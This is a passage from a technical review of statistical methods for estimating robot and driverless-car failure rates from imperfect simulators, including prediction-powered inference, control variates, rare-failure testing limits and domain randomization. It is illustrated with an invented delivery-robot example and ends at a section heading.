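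Other assumptions include label shift, in which the proportions of failures and passes change but failures still look like failures did before, and passes like passes. *PAC-Bayesian Domain Adaptation Bounds for Multiclass Learners* (2022) lists several of these assumptions and notes that most can't be tested in practice, and that few researchers test the ones that can. Simulation is a partial exception because paired tests can check covariate shift directly, but these tests would take thousands of crossings when failures are rare.

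Reweighting is the usual response to covariate shift, and the impossibility results apply to it too. Ben David and colleagues describe pairs of tasks that look identical in the available data, where reweighting the training examples greatly improves the classifier for one task and badly damages it for the other. The earlier correction for unsignalled turns is unaffected because it reweighted the results of a fixed policy, and it is exact if the simulator covers every situation and gets the outcomes right. Reweighting data to train or select a policy is riskier, because the resulting policy may behave differently in situations that the simulator represents badly.

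### Training driving perception in simulation

Researchers have had more success using the theory to improve systems than to certify them. In *Towards Optimal Strategies for Training Self-Driving Perception Models in Simulation*, Acuna, Philion and Fidler (2021) trained networks to mark the positions of nearby vehicles on an overhead map. They took the labelled training data from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and tested the networks on nuScenes, a set of real recordings.

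Acuna and colleagues treat a version of the theorem as a list of requirements. The simulated error has to be low, the network's representations of simulated and real images have to be similar, and λ has to be small. Designers control what the simulator contains, so they can try to make λ small when they generate the data. Simulators usually place vehicles according to the road layout. Acuna and colleagues instead placed them with a probability that falls with sideways distance from the car, reaching zero at 50 metres. The resulting scenes ignore the roads, but their vehicle positions match nuScenes better. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the mismatch, fell from 0.0014 to 0.00057.

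This matters because they then trained the network to stop a second component from telling simulated from real data using the network's internal features. Suppose a car is present in 10% of simulated images and 20% of real ones, and the features become indistinguishable. The network must then predict a car equally often in both sets of images, so its error rates on the two sets add up to at least 10%. A theorem that Acuna and colleagues cite correctly shows that this sum can't be zero, but for these numbers its lower bound is only about 0.5%, which is 20 times too low.

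The paper's training method could compensate for differences in the number of vehicle models, the design of the maps and the processing of camera images. A developer could use this result to decide which parts of a simulator to improve first. Estimating a crash rate would take another step, because missing a vehicle matters only if it changes what the car does.

### Distributionally robust certificates

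A distributionally robust certificate gives the worst failure rate over a set of possible realities, such as every distribution within a KL divergence of 0.01 from the simulator. The total variation, KL and density-ratio bounds can all be read this way. Vincent and colleagues' additive bound can too, since it covers every reality whose cost distribution is within α of the simulated one. They also describe robot controllers that limit the average cost of the worst few per cent of runs for every distribution within a given Wasserstein distance of the data, and another that does something similar with the KL divergence.

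Such a certificate can be exact and still be far above the real failure rate. The KL bound of 0.0038 can't be lowered, because one reality in the set does fail that often. That reality has the same kinds of failures and passes as the simulator, but its failures are 38 times more frequent. The real streets may be nothing like it. The only ways to tighten the result are to shrink the set or to choose one that excludes implausible realities.

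Sangeerth and colleagues take the second route with state-dependent error limits, which rule out large errors in states where those errors don't occur. But their limits apply to the gap between two models, so they don't show how tight such a certificate would be for a physical robot.

The size of the set has to be estimated from data, and the error in that estimate can cancel the improvement the certificate offers. Suppose the company sorts its 500 real crossings into 50 kinds and calculates the KL divergence between their frequencies and the simulator's. Even if the simulator's frequencies were exactly right, chance variation would produce a divergence of about 49/1,000, or 0.049. Using that value as the size of the set gives a bound of about 0.013 on the real failure rate, twice the bound from the same 500 crossings without the simulator.

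## Correcting simulated results with a few paired real trials

The additive and domain adaptation bounds both allow for the largest discrepancy that might exist. With paired tests, a developer can instead measure the simulator's average error and correct for it. Some of the chance variation in a real result, such as the effect of an unusually busy street, also appears in its simulated copy and cancels when the developer subtracts one result from the other.

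### Prediction-powered inference

Statisticians introduced prediction-powered inference in 2023 for studies that combine a few careful measurements with many cheap predictions, such as galaxy images that people label by hand and a computer labels in bulk. For a simulator, it works like this:

1. Draw many situations at random from the deployment distribution and build a simulated copy of each.
2. Run the policy in every copy.
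3. Pick a few of the situations at random and run the same policy there in reality.
4. In each pair, subtract the simulated result from the real one. The average of these differences is the rectifier.
5. Add the rectifier to the average of the remaining simulated results.

With n pairs and N further simulated runs, the estimate is

p̂ = (1/N) · Σ f′ⱼ + (1/n) · Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ),

where Yᵢ is a real result, fᵢ is its simulated copy and f′ⱼ is a simulated result without a real partner.

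The delivery robot's failures are too rare to make a readable example, so this one uses how often the robot turns back to the kerb after setting off. Suppose the company has 200 paired crossings, and has also filmed 10,000 other crossing situations and rebuilt them in the simulator.

| | Turned back in simulation | Went on in simulation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turned back in reality | 44 | 16 | 60 |
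| Went on in reality | 6 | 134 | 140 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

The robot turned back in 30% of the 200 real crossings and 25% of their simulated copies, so the rectifier, the difference between these rates, is 5 percentage points. It turned back in 22% of the other 10,000 simulated crossings, and adding the rectifier gives a corrected estimate of 27%. This is below the 30% from the real crossings because those 200 situations were a little harder than usual. In simulation, the robot turned back in 25% of them, compared with 22% of the others.

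The standard error of the real rate alone is 3.2 points. The corrected estimate has a standard error of 2.4 points because the paired differences vary less than the real results. Its approximate 95% interval is 22% to 32%, compared with 24% to 36% from the real crossings alone. Matching this precision without the simulator would take about 380 real crossings.

### Why a poor simulator only widens the interval

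The rectifier is on average p_real − p_sim, so the simulated rate cancels out, as it did in the additive bound. The simulator's error therefore doesn't bias the estimate, however large it is. The simulator's quality affects only how much the paired differences vary.

If the simulated robot never turned back, every simulated result would be 0, the rectifier would equal the real rate, and the interval would be the same as the one from real crossings alone. If each simulated result were a coin toss, the standard error would rise to 4.8 points and the interval would be about one and a half times as wide as the one from real crossings alone, though it would still contain the true rate as often as claimed. The correction therefore helps only if the variance of the paired differences is below the variance of the real results.

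These intervals use the normal approximation, which can fail when there are few pairs. A betting calculation gives intervals that are valid for any number of trials. For every candidate value m of the true rate, the analyst starts an imaginary account with 1 unit. Before each trial, she bets part of it that the result will be above or below m. If m is the true rate, the bets are fair, and the account has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. She rejects every candidate whose account reaches 20, and the remaining candidates form a 95% interval.

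The rule of three is a special case of this betting method. In the 500 real crossings without a failure, the largest stake allowed multiplies the account by 1/(1 − m) after each pass. The account reaches 20 when (1 − m)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives the same bound of 0.006.

The analyst can get an interval for the corrected estimate by computing one interval for the rectifier and another for the simulated average, then adding them. Because the rectifier is less certain, she would assign it most of the 5% error, perhaps 4.5%.

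### SureSim

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) applied prediction-powered inference to a robot arm and called the method SureSim. They gathered about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and generated a 3D model of each from a single photograph. For the extra simulated trials, they took up to 2,100 objects from a public library. They scored each trial from 0 (no grasp) to 1 (full success), with partial credit in between.

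To make the simulated copies more predictive, they used the same random seed for both runs in a pair, because the policies choose their movements partly at random. They also averaged each simulated result over 20 starting positions within a 2 cm square around the real one.

One policy had learned to put a tomato on a plate from 200 demonstrations, and the researchers tested it on other objects. The other was π0, a general-purpose model that they had fine-tuned on seven objects. Each test used 60 pairs and 90% confidence:

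| Test | Average real score | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Variance of real scores | Variance of paired differences | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.246 | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.825 | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π0, without the hardest position | 0.983 | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

Judging by the two variances, unlimited simulation could save almost half of the real trials for the tomato policy. The measured saving was smaller, probably because intervals with guaranteed coverage at 60 trials are wider than those from the normal approximation.

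In the last row, the gap was too large for simulation to help. Without the hardest starting position, π0 almost always succeeded on the real arm, and the simulator did not predict its few poor results. The paired differences varied twice as much as the real scores, so no amount of simulation could have narrowed the interval. Anyone certifying a reliable policy may face the same problem, because when failures are rare there is little variation for a simulator to predict.

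Adding simulated runs soon stops helping, even when the correlation is moderate. With four starting positions, Badithela and colleagues raised the number of extra simulated runs to 50,000 by reusing objects, but SureSim's interval stopped shrinking at about 5,000 because the uncertainty in the 60 paired differences remained.

### Control variates

Prediction-powered inference adds the whole simulated correction, even when the simulator deserves little trust. The method of control variates multiplies every simulated result by a weight β, chosen to make the variance of the estimate as small as possible. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, a paper from NVIDIA, give the variance for the best β:

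Var(p̂) = (1/n) · (1 − N/(N + n) · ρ²) · Var(Y),

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results over the pairs. If ρ is zero, the best β is zero and the formula reduces to the variance of the real trials alone. In the delivery-robot example, ρ is 0.73 and the best β is 0.76. The estimate becomes 27.7%, with a standard error of 2.2 points.

With plentiful simulation, the share of real trials saved is about ρ², where ρ is the correlation between simulated and real results. A correlation of 0.9 saves about 81% of the trials, and a correlation of 0.3 saves about 9%. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the same rule of thumb and finds that it becomes less accurate with fewer than 20 real results.

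This rule is hard to plan around because the correlation is uncertain. For a correlation of 0.59 measured on 60 pairs, a standard 95% interval runs from 0.40 to 0.73, so the saving could be anywhere from 16% to 54%. Abuelsamen estimates that it takes several hundred pairs to tell two correlations apart.

Luo and colleagues tested the method on real driving by rebuilding recorded drives in a neural reconstruction simulator and running the same driving policy that had produced the recordings. At intersections, they had 138 pairs of real and simulated episodes and 781 further simulated episodes. Control variates cut the variance of the estimated closest distance to another vehicle by 82.9%. Real driving alone would have needed 807 episodes to reach the same variance.

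The correlation in that test was 0.995, and it was above 0.9 for the other measure, distance from the centre of the lane. Both measures are continuous, and high correlations on them are weak evidence about crashes. In a scene rebuilt from a recording, the other cars probably start where they really were, which already fixes much of the closest distance. The reported variances imply that closest distances varied by about 12 metres between episodes (assuming the paper's unit is metres), and that the real distance typically differed from the value predicted from simulation by about 1.2 metres. That error hardly matters for an average of 10 metres, but it is large enough that a predicted near-miss could be a collision in reality. Luo and colleagues set aside measures of rare, extreme outcomes, which they call critical to validation but outside the paper's focus.

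Luo and colleagues' other physical test used a four-legged robot that had to follow a commanded velocity for two seconds. Over 200 pairs, the correlation between simulated and real tracking error was only 0.07, and the correction barely helped. They then used 50 of the pairs to train a model that predicts the real error from the simulated error and the command. The correlation rose to 0.62, and they calculate that 145 pairs could then replace 200 real tests. But that count excludes the 50 training pairs, which bring the total to 195. The variance of the final estimate fell by only about 6%. Such a model would be more useful if developers could train it on pairs they already had, such as tests from other kinds of road.

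Luo and colleagues calculate the interval from a variance estimated on the pairs, so it can be too narrow if that estimate is too low. Badithela and colleagues tested this on artificial data with a known mean. With 100 pairs and a growing number of simulated results, the control-variate intervals contained the true mean less often than their stated confidence level in the cases where they were narrower than SureSim's. Badithela and colleagues developed SureSim, the rival method, but the weakness follows from how the control-variate interval is calculated.

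The control-variate interval also widens quickly at high confidence if it uses Chebyshev's inequality, which makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Going from 95% to 99.9% confidence makes that interval about seven times as wide, while bounds of the kind SureSim uses become about 1.4 times as wide.

### Methods from 2026

Xu and colleagues, whose paired grasping tests appeared earlier, use prediction-powered inference as the standard real-world check in their MetaFine framework. Their hybrid protocol combines 20 paired runs with 1,000 simulated ones. They repeated it with three sets of pairs for each of two policies, and compared the results with 300 separate real runs:

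| Policy | Success in 300 real runs | Estimates from 20 real runs | Corrected estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 65.0% | 75%, 55%, 75% | 70%, 66%, 71% |
| π0 | 60.3% | 65%, 65%, 55% | 57%, 57%, 62% |

The corrected estimates are closer together and their largest errors are smaller, but there are only three sets of 20 pairs. For π0.5, the simulated and real results differed in 19 of the 60 pairs, so the variance of the paired differences was 0.31, compared with 0.22 for the real results. Over many sets of 20, the corrected estimates should therefore vary more than the uncorrected ones. By the same calculation, three corrected estimates would agree this closely only about 4% of the time. Xu and colleagues may have been lucky, or the sets may have been more alike than random draws would be. The best weight β would have reduced the variance by about 10%, because the correlation between simulated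 and real results was only 0.32.

Two papers from Iowa State University present methods that don't require paired trials. Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, use a collection of simulators to decide how much weight each real result gets in the average. They prove that the weighted average beats the plain one if the weights reduce variance enough to make up for the bias they introduce. Their method gives an estimate but no interval.

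Chen and Weng (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process*, compute the interval with the betting calculation described above, using the simulators to set the stakes. Accurate simulators make the accounts of wrong candidates grow faster, so the interval narrows sooner. The interval is still valid if the simulators are poor, because the bets remain fair for the true rate even when the stakes are badly sized. It also holds at every point in the test series, so a company could stop testing as soon as the result was clear. The paper's examples are all synthetic.

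None of these methods has been shown to work on rare failures. Mahboob and colleagues' method covers failure probability as a special case, and MetaFine's results are passes and failures, but MetaFine's policies fail more than a third of the time. The nearest driving result is in *Sim2Val*, where Luo and colleagues compared two simulators. They used runs in which the other cars could not react to estimate how often the time to collision fell below one second in reactive runs, which take more compute. At intersections the correlation was about 0.43, enough to reduce the number of reactive runs needed by at most 18%.

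TeraSim corrects its crash frequencies without paired trials, by tuning how often simulated drivers make errors to match real crash statistics. Liu and colleagues assume that the number of crashes due to a given human error is proportional to how often drivers make that error. This assumption fails for crashes that require two drivers to err at once, because doubling both error rates would quadruple those crashes. The correction also covers only crashes among human drivers, so it can't show how far off the simulator's results are for the policy under test.

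### When the assumptions fail

A poor simulator doesn't invalidate the interval from a paired correction, but three other problems do.

**The paired situations are not a random sample of the situations met in deployment.** Suppose the delivery-robot company runs all 200 pairs in daylight, but 30% of crossings happen at dusk. The simulator understates the rate of turning back by 5 points in daylight and 25 points at dusk. The true rate is then 33%, just above the interval of 22% to 32%, and more simulation would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. Luo and colleagues warn that real test data often over-represent interesting or dangerous situations.

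One check is to compare the simulated results on the paired situations with those on the rest. In SureSim's test with four starting positions, π0 averaged 0.820 in simulation on the paired objects and 0.772 on the library objects, so the correction lowers π0's estimated real score from 0.825 to about 0.78. This makes the estimate better if the paired objects were unusually easy, but worse if the library objects are harder than those the robot will meet. Badithela and colleagues acknowledge that they had to assume both sets came from the same population. The check also can't detect a factor that the simulator ignores. For example, if dusk makes no difference to the simulated robot, a difference in lighting between the two sets won't affect the averages.

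When the simulated and real distributions differ in a known way, developers can reweight the simulated results. *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026) does this while training a policy, weighting each simulated state and action by how often it occurs in reality relative to simulation. Errors in these weights carry over to the corrected results.

Like α in the additive bound, the rectifier may not apply after the robot is retrained. The company couldn't detect this error from simulated data alone, so it would need new paired trials.

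The correction works only if the company builds the simulated copies of the paired scenes exactly as it builds its other simulated scenes. Suppose its engineers investigate the 22 pairs that disagree and adjust each simulated scene until it matches the real outcome. The rectifier falls to zero, the estimate falls from 27% to 22%, and the interval shrinks to between 21% and 23%. The result looks more precise because the adjusted pairs no longer show the simulator's error, but that error remains in the other 10,000 scenes. A fresh set of pairs, built before anyone knows the real outcomes, would show the disagreement again.

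## Why the discrepancy is hardest to measure where failures are rare

The paired correction worked for the hypothetical delivery robot's turns back to the kerb because the robot turned back in 60 of its 200 real crossings. The company cares more about failures, which may happen once in 10,000 crossings, so a few hundred real crossings will probably contain none. A better formula can't solve this, because very different real failure rates can produce the same results in a small number of tests.

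### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose that in one crossing in 2,000, a low sun reflects off a wet street into the robot's camera, and that the simulator doesn't model this glare. In world A, glare doesn't change the robot's failure rate. In world B, glare hides every approaching car, so the robot always fails. In all other conditions, the robot fails once in 10,000 crossings in both worlds, as it does in the simulator. The discrepancy is therefore zero in world A and about 0.0005 in world B.

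Let η be the probability of the condition in which the worlds differ, here 0.0005. The chance that n independent crossings all miss it is

(1 − η)ⁿ ≈ e^(−nη),

which is 78% for 500 crossings. When they do miss it, any given set of results is exactly as likely in world A as in world B, so no bound, corrected estimate or trained predictor that the company derives from the results can tell the worlds apart. The million simulated crossings don't help, because the company has the same simulator in both worlds. It would need about 6,000 real crossings for a 95% chance of meeting glare even once.

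Similar reasoning limits how low an upper confidence bound can go. Suppose a robot fails at rate η, and a method reports a bound below η whenever all n crossings pass. This happens with probability (1 − η)ⁿ, and the method is wrong each time. For the method to be right in at least 95% of experiments, (1 − η)ⁿ can be at most 0.05, so for 500 crossings η must be at least about 0.006. The 3/n rule gives the same value, so no other formula can improve on it. Without further assumptions, 500 crossings with no failure can't rule out any failure rate below about 0.6% at 95% confidence.

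### How many real tests it takes

By the same rule, supporting a claimed failure rate of 0.0001 takes about 30,000 crossings without a failure. Twenty robots making 50 crossings a day each would finish in a month. But a robot whose real rate is exactly 0.0001 has only a 5% chance of getting through that many crossings without a failure. For an 80% chance, its real rate would have to be about 13 times lower. One failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 crossings, and changing the policy restarts the count unless the company can show that the earlier crossings still apply.

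For cars the numbers are far larger. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, calculated how many miles driverless cars would have to cover to be compared with human drivers at 95% confidence:

| Aim | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
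| Show a rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The first row is the rule of three. For the second, a relative error of 20% requires about (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 events, and 96 deaths at the human rate take 8.8 billion miles. The third uses

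n = λ · ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ))²,

where λ₀ is the human rate and λ the car's rate. The value 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. As λ approaches λ₀, the required mileage grows without limit, and a 5% improvement in the death rate would take 215 billion miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. A fleet of 3,000 such cars could cover 275 million miles in five months, but by then the public would already be exposed to the risk that the company is trying to measure. Kalra and Paddock's figures are also optimistic because they treat the human rate as fixed, when it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. They recommend supplementing road tests with simulation and other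 methods, but warn that even with these methods, safety may remain uncertain until the cars are in public use.

Engineers had met the same limit earlier in aviation. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Waiting for a single failure would take 1.1 million years when testing one copy of the system, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies.

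They also examined two possible shortcuts. A reliability growth model extrapolates the improvement that engineers see as they remove faults. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fault was fixed to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. The other shortcut is to test faster than real time. Testing would take only 1.3 years for a system that receives one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to test on each input. But a flight controller receives ten or more inputs every second, so there is no idle time to skip.

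The delivery robot is closer to the slow system, and its million simulated crossings are a kind of accelerated test. But such a test measures the real failure rate only if its inputs match those in actual use, and the simulator never produces glare.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach the same limit from Bayesian statistics, which treats probability as a degree of belief. Suppose a system has run for a time t₀ without failing, and the observer had no prior opinion about its reliability. The probability that it runs for a further time t without failing is then

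t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If we count crossings instead of hours, the delivery robot has a 50% chance of failing within its next 500 crossings, and about a 1.6% chance of completing the next 30,000 without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini add that testers who want a median time to failure of a million hours, but can test for only 1,000 hours, must essentially believe the system meets that target before they start.

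### Agreement when nothing fails

Close agreement between simulation and reality can't make up for the missing failures. A simulator can pass the fidelity test of Zhao and colleagues because it shares an inaccuracy with a small real sample. This is a particular danger when failures are very rare, because a small sample will usually contain none. Putting the delivery robot's results into their formula would certify the simulator to a tolerance of about 0.00012, even though 500 crossings can't rule out a real rate 50 times higher. The formula estimates the real sampling error from the observed failures, so with no failures the estimate is zero. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the normal approximation behind the formula breaks down when failures are rare.

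Failing the fidelity test is more informative than passing it. Zhao and colleagues consider failure a good indication that either the simulator is inaccurate or the real sample is unrepresentative. They also recommend repeating the test as real data accumulate after deployment, when glare would eventually appear.

Prediction-powered inference has a similar weakness. If none of the 500 pairs contains a failure on either side, every paired difference is zero, and the corrected estimate is the simulated rate of 0.0001. Because the differences don't vary, the normal approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.00008 to 0.00012. A valid interval would have to extend to about 0.006.

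Suppose the simulator were very good at predicting individual failures, with a correlation of 0.9 between simulated and real outcomes. The control variates of Luo and colleagues would then reduce the number of real crossings needed to estimate a rate of 0.0001 to within 10% from a million to about 190,000. The company couldn't plan on that reduction, because it can't calculate a correlation from pairs that all passed, and if the real rate is 0.0001, there is only a 5% chance that 500 pairs include even one real failure.

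Every way round this limit uses an assumption in place of the missing data.

### Staging the rare condition

The company can measure how often glare occurs and how the robot copes with it in separate tests. Suppose it wets a closed track when the sun is low and runs 60 crossings there, and the robot passes them all. The upper confidence bound on its failure rate in glare is then about 4.9%. Meanwhile, a camera at the kerb records 20,000 real crossing situations, 10 of which have glare, so the upper bound on the frequency of glare is about 0.00085. Glare failures therefore occur in at most

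0.00085 × 0.049 ≈ 0.00004

of crossings. Both bounds hold together with at least 90% confidence. Reaching the same conclusion by waiting for glare failures on the street would take about 56,000 real crossings.

Random testing is sometimes a better use of a test budget than staging. Zhao and colleagues analyse a fault that can occur in only one condition. Dividing tests equally among k conditions is more likely than random testing to find the fault when that condition makes up much less than 1/k of actual use, and less likely when it makes up much more. With 500 tests and 50 conditions, a company would test glare ten times, while 500 random crossings would include it 0.25 times on average. Parked vans block the view in 4% of real crossings, so random testing would include about 20 such crossings, twice as many as the staged programme.

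The method assumes that the robot fails as often in staged glare as in natural glare. If it fails only when the lens is also dirty, 60 runs with a clean lens will miss the problem. There is little evidence on whether this assumption holds. In Fremont and colleagues' track tests, repeats of the same case were sometimes safe and sometimes unsafe, so small details of the staging can affect whether a run counts as a failure.

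The company also has to think of glare before it can stage it. It could film more crossings to look for conditions it missed, but it would have to film about 30,000 without finding a new one to show that missed conditions occur in less than 0.0001 of crossings. Staging still relies on weaker assumptions than the other methods, because the company measures both factors directly and can make the track conditions more realistic if it doubts them.

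### Extrapolating from near misses

Near misses are far more common than collisions, so the company could try to predict the rare events from the common ones. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, describes how the largest values in a sample thin out. Above a high threshold u, the chance of exceeding it by a further amount y is approximately

P(X > u + y) = P(X > u) · (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape of the tail. At ξ = 0 the tail is exponential.

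Suppose 50 of the 500 real crossings made someone brake harder than 1 m/s², by 0.5 m/s² more on average, and that braking at 4 m/s² or more counts as a failure. The predicted failure rate depends heavily on the shape:

| Shape of the tail | ξ | Predicted failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ends at a maximum | −0.2 | 0 |
| Exponential | 0 | 0.00025 |
| Heavy | 0.2 | 0.001 |

All three shapes fit the observed average. With 50 values, the standard error of ξ is about 0.14, so the data can't reliably distinguish between them. The predictions range from a robot that never fails in this way to one that barely meets the company's target of 0.001.

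The extrapolation also assumes that failures are more extreme versions of near misses. This is plausible when the robot misjudges a gap slightly, since a slightly worse misjudgement leads to harder braking, but not for glare in world B, where the robot either sees the car or doesn't. Littlewood and Strigini argue that continuity assumptions can't be used to validate software, because its failures come from particular combinations of events rather than from too much of some identifiable stress. The company could test the method in its simulator by extrapolating from 500 simulated crossings and comparing the result with the failure rate measured over the million. Success would show that the simulated drivers' braking has a regular tail, but real drivers might behave differently.

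### Pooling earlier versions

If the company has tested many versions of its policy, it could combine their results. Suppose each of 19 earlier versions completed 500 real crossings without a failure. Those 9,500 crossings put an upper bound of about 0.0003 on the versions' average failure rate. But the average would also be about 0.0003 if one version failed at a rate of 0.006 and the other 18 never failed. The company can apply the average to a new version only if it assumes that all the versions have about the same failure rate. It needs the same assumption to pool their discrepancies, since 500 crossings don't show whether any one version's discrepancy is zero or 0.005.

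Littlewood and Strigini identify two errors in this kind of inference. The earlier products are only a sample of their population, and the new product may not belong to that population at all. They point out that no convincing measure of similarity between software products exists, so it is hard to rule out the second error. They also calculate how much a record of success can support even if the new product does belong. With no prior opinion and n successes in n earlier products, the expected probability that the next one succeeds is

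(n + 1) / (n + 2).

For 19 versions, that is 95%. To reach 99.9%, the company would need 998 successful versions.

Repairs raise the same difficulty. Littlewood and Strigini note that most reliability growth models assume every repair works, but a bad repair can introduce a new fault of any severity. They see no way to gain confidence in a repair except by running the repaired software for a long time without the repair causing a failure. Retraining changes a policy much more than a typical repair changes software, so the case for pooling is weaker still.

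### Letting the simulator choose the real tests

Instead of drawing real tests at random, the company could aim them at conditions where the simulator may be wrong. Parashar and colleagues did this in the tests of a robot arm and a small racing car described earlier:

1. Run many simulations with different amounts of noise, and mark the starting conditions in which the machine fails.
2. Choose the first real tests from the remaining conditions, which the simulator predicts are safe. Favour conditions in which the machine passes through a wide range of states.
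3. Fit a statistical predictor to the simulated failures and the real results. Run the next real test in a condition that the predictor rates as safe, as far as possible from all earlier tests, then update the predictor and repeat.

The resulting predictors did much better than simulation alone. But about half of the randomly chosen real runs used to check them failed, so the researchers were looking for large regions of failure.

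Small failure regions are much harder to find. Suppose two numbers, each scaled from 0 to 1, describe a crossing, and the robot fails in a square with sides of 0.1. Thirty evenly spaced tests would have about a 30% chance of hitting that square. If ten numbers describe a crossing, testing every combination of one high and one low value for each takes 1,024 tests.

The method also assumes that the search varies whatever causes the failures. If it varies only the speed and distance of the nearest car, and not the sun's angle, it can find failures caused by glare only by luck. Even when the method finds a failure, the company needs to know how often the conditions that caused it occur before it can calculate a failure rate.

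### Starting from a conservative prior

The company might argue that it knows more about its robot than 500 crossings show. A Bayesian analysis can include this knowledge through a prior, a probability distribution expressing what the analyst believes about the failure rate before testing. A complete prior is hard to justify, so conservative Bayesian inference uses only a partial belief. It then takes whichever prior consistent with that belief gives the least favourable result.

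Suppose the company's engineers are 90% sure that the real failure rate is at most 0.0001, and they want to know how sure they can be that it is below 0.001. In the worst case, the 90% sits at exactly 0.0001 and the remaining 10% just above 0.001, where a series of passes does least to rule it out. After n crossings without a failure, their confidence is

0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ).

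| Prior belief that the rate is at most 0.0001 | Confidence in a rate below 0.001 after 500 crossings | Crossings needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61% | about 3,270 |
| 80% | 86% | about 1,730 |
| 90% | 93% | about 830 |

Someone who starts out 90% sure needs about a quarter of the 3,000 crossings that the rule of three requires, while someone who starts out only 50% sure needs no fewer than 3,000. The reduction comes entirely from the prior belief, so the claim is only as well supported as that belief.

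The reasons would have to come from evidence such as the simulator's credibility assessment, the quality of the software development and the record of earlier versions. Zhao and colleagues say that finding suitable priors for driverless cars, and translating them into beliefs about the failure rate, is still an open problem. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining a good development record with a long test without failures would not improve confidence dramatically.

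A small doubt about a claimed failure rate can matter more than the rate itself. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) studies claims that experts make about a system without being certain of them. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that the robot's failure rate is at most 0.0001, and no one knows how bad the rate is if she is wrong. The most cautious assumption is that the robot would then always fail. Under that assumption, the probability of failure on the next crossing is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0101, and almost all of it comes from the 1% of doubt.

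The table above also assumes that every pass is equally strong evidence against every possible cause of failure. This gives the passes too much weight if the company's records show that none of the 500 crossings had glare, because the results are then equally likely in worlds A and B. Engineers who began by thinking world A nine times as likely as world B should still think so, and a sceptic who began with the opposite view should keep it too.

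## Domain randomization and the claim that reality lies inside the simulated range

In the invented delivery-robot example, glare is dangerous because the simulator never produces it. The company could add glare, then vary everything else it is unsure of, such as the grip of the pavement, the camera's delay and how late drivers brake. This technique, called domain randomization, varies a simulator's settings widely during training or testing so that the real world may fall within the range. It is best supported as a training method, and often produces policies that work better on real machines. The claim that the failure rate over the simulated range is a bound on the real failure rate needs much stronger evidence.

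### What developers vary, and on what schedule

A setting is one complete choice of values for everything that varies. *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer* (2019) gives the usual objective of finding the policy with the highest average score over settings drawn from a chosen distribution.

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) popularised the idea in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a neural network to locate objects on a table from a single webcam image, using deliberately unrealistic simulated images. Every surface had random colours or patterns, up to ten other objects cluttered the table, and the lights and camera position changed from image to image. They suggested that with enough variety, the network might treat the real world as "just another variation". The network never trained on images of the real table,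 but it located objects in 480 real photographs with an average error of about 1.5 cm. That was three to five times its error on the simulated images, which was 0.3 to 0.5 cm.

A year later, OpenAI applied the idea to physics. Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, trained a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block to a series of target orientations. They drew new physical values at the start of each simulated attempt and kept them until it ended:

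| Setting | Range, relative to the starting value |
|---|---|
| Size of the object | 95% to 105% |
| Mass of the object and the robot's parts | 50% to 150% |
| Surface friction | 70% to 130% |
| Damping in the joints | 30% to 300% |
| Strength of the joint controllers' response | 75% to 150% |

They also varied gravity, added noise and delays, and pushed the block with small random forces.

These ranges stayed fixed throughout training, which *Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation* (2026) calls static randomization, as opposed to adaptive methods that change the ranges along the way. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, let the policy's own results set the schedule:

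1. Start with a single setting, calibrated on the real hand.
2. Pick one parameter and fix it at the lower or upper end of its current range. Draw all the others at random and run the policy.
3. After enough of these runs, push that end of the range outwards if the average number of successes is above a threshold. Pull it back if the average is below a second, lower threshold.
4. Repeat with another parameter, and keep training on settings drawn from the whole range.

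Researchers still use this schedule. *EigenDEXplore* (2026) widens the ranges of noise, delays and physical properties while a simulated hand learns to turn a cube.

### What the robot hand showed

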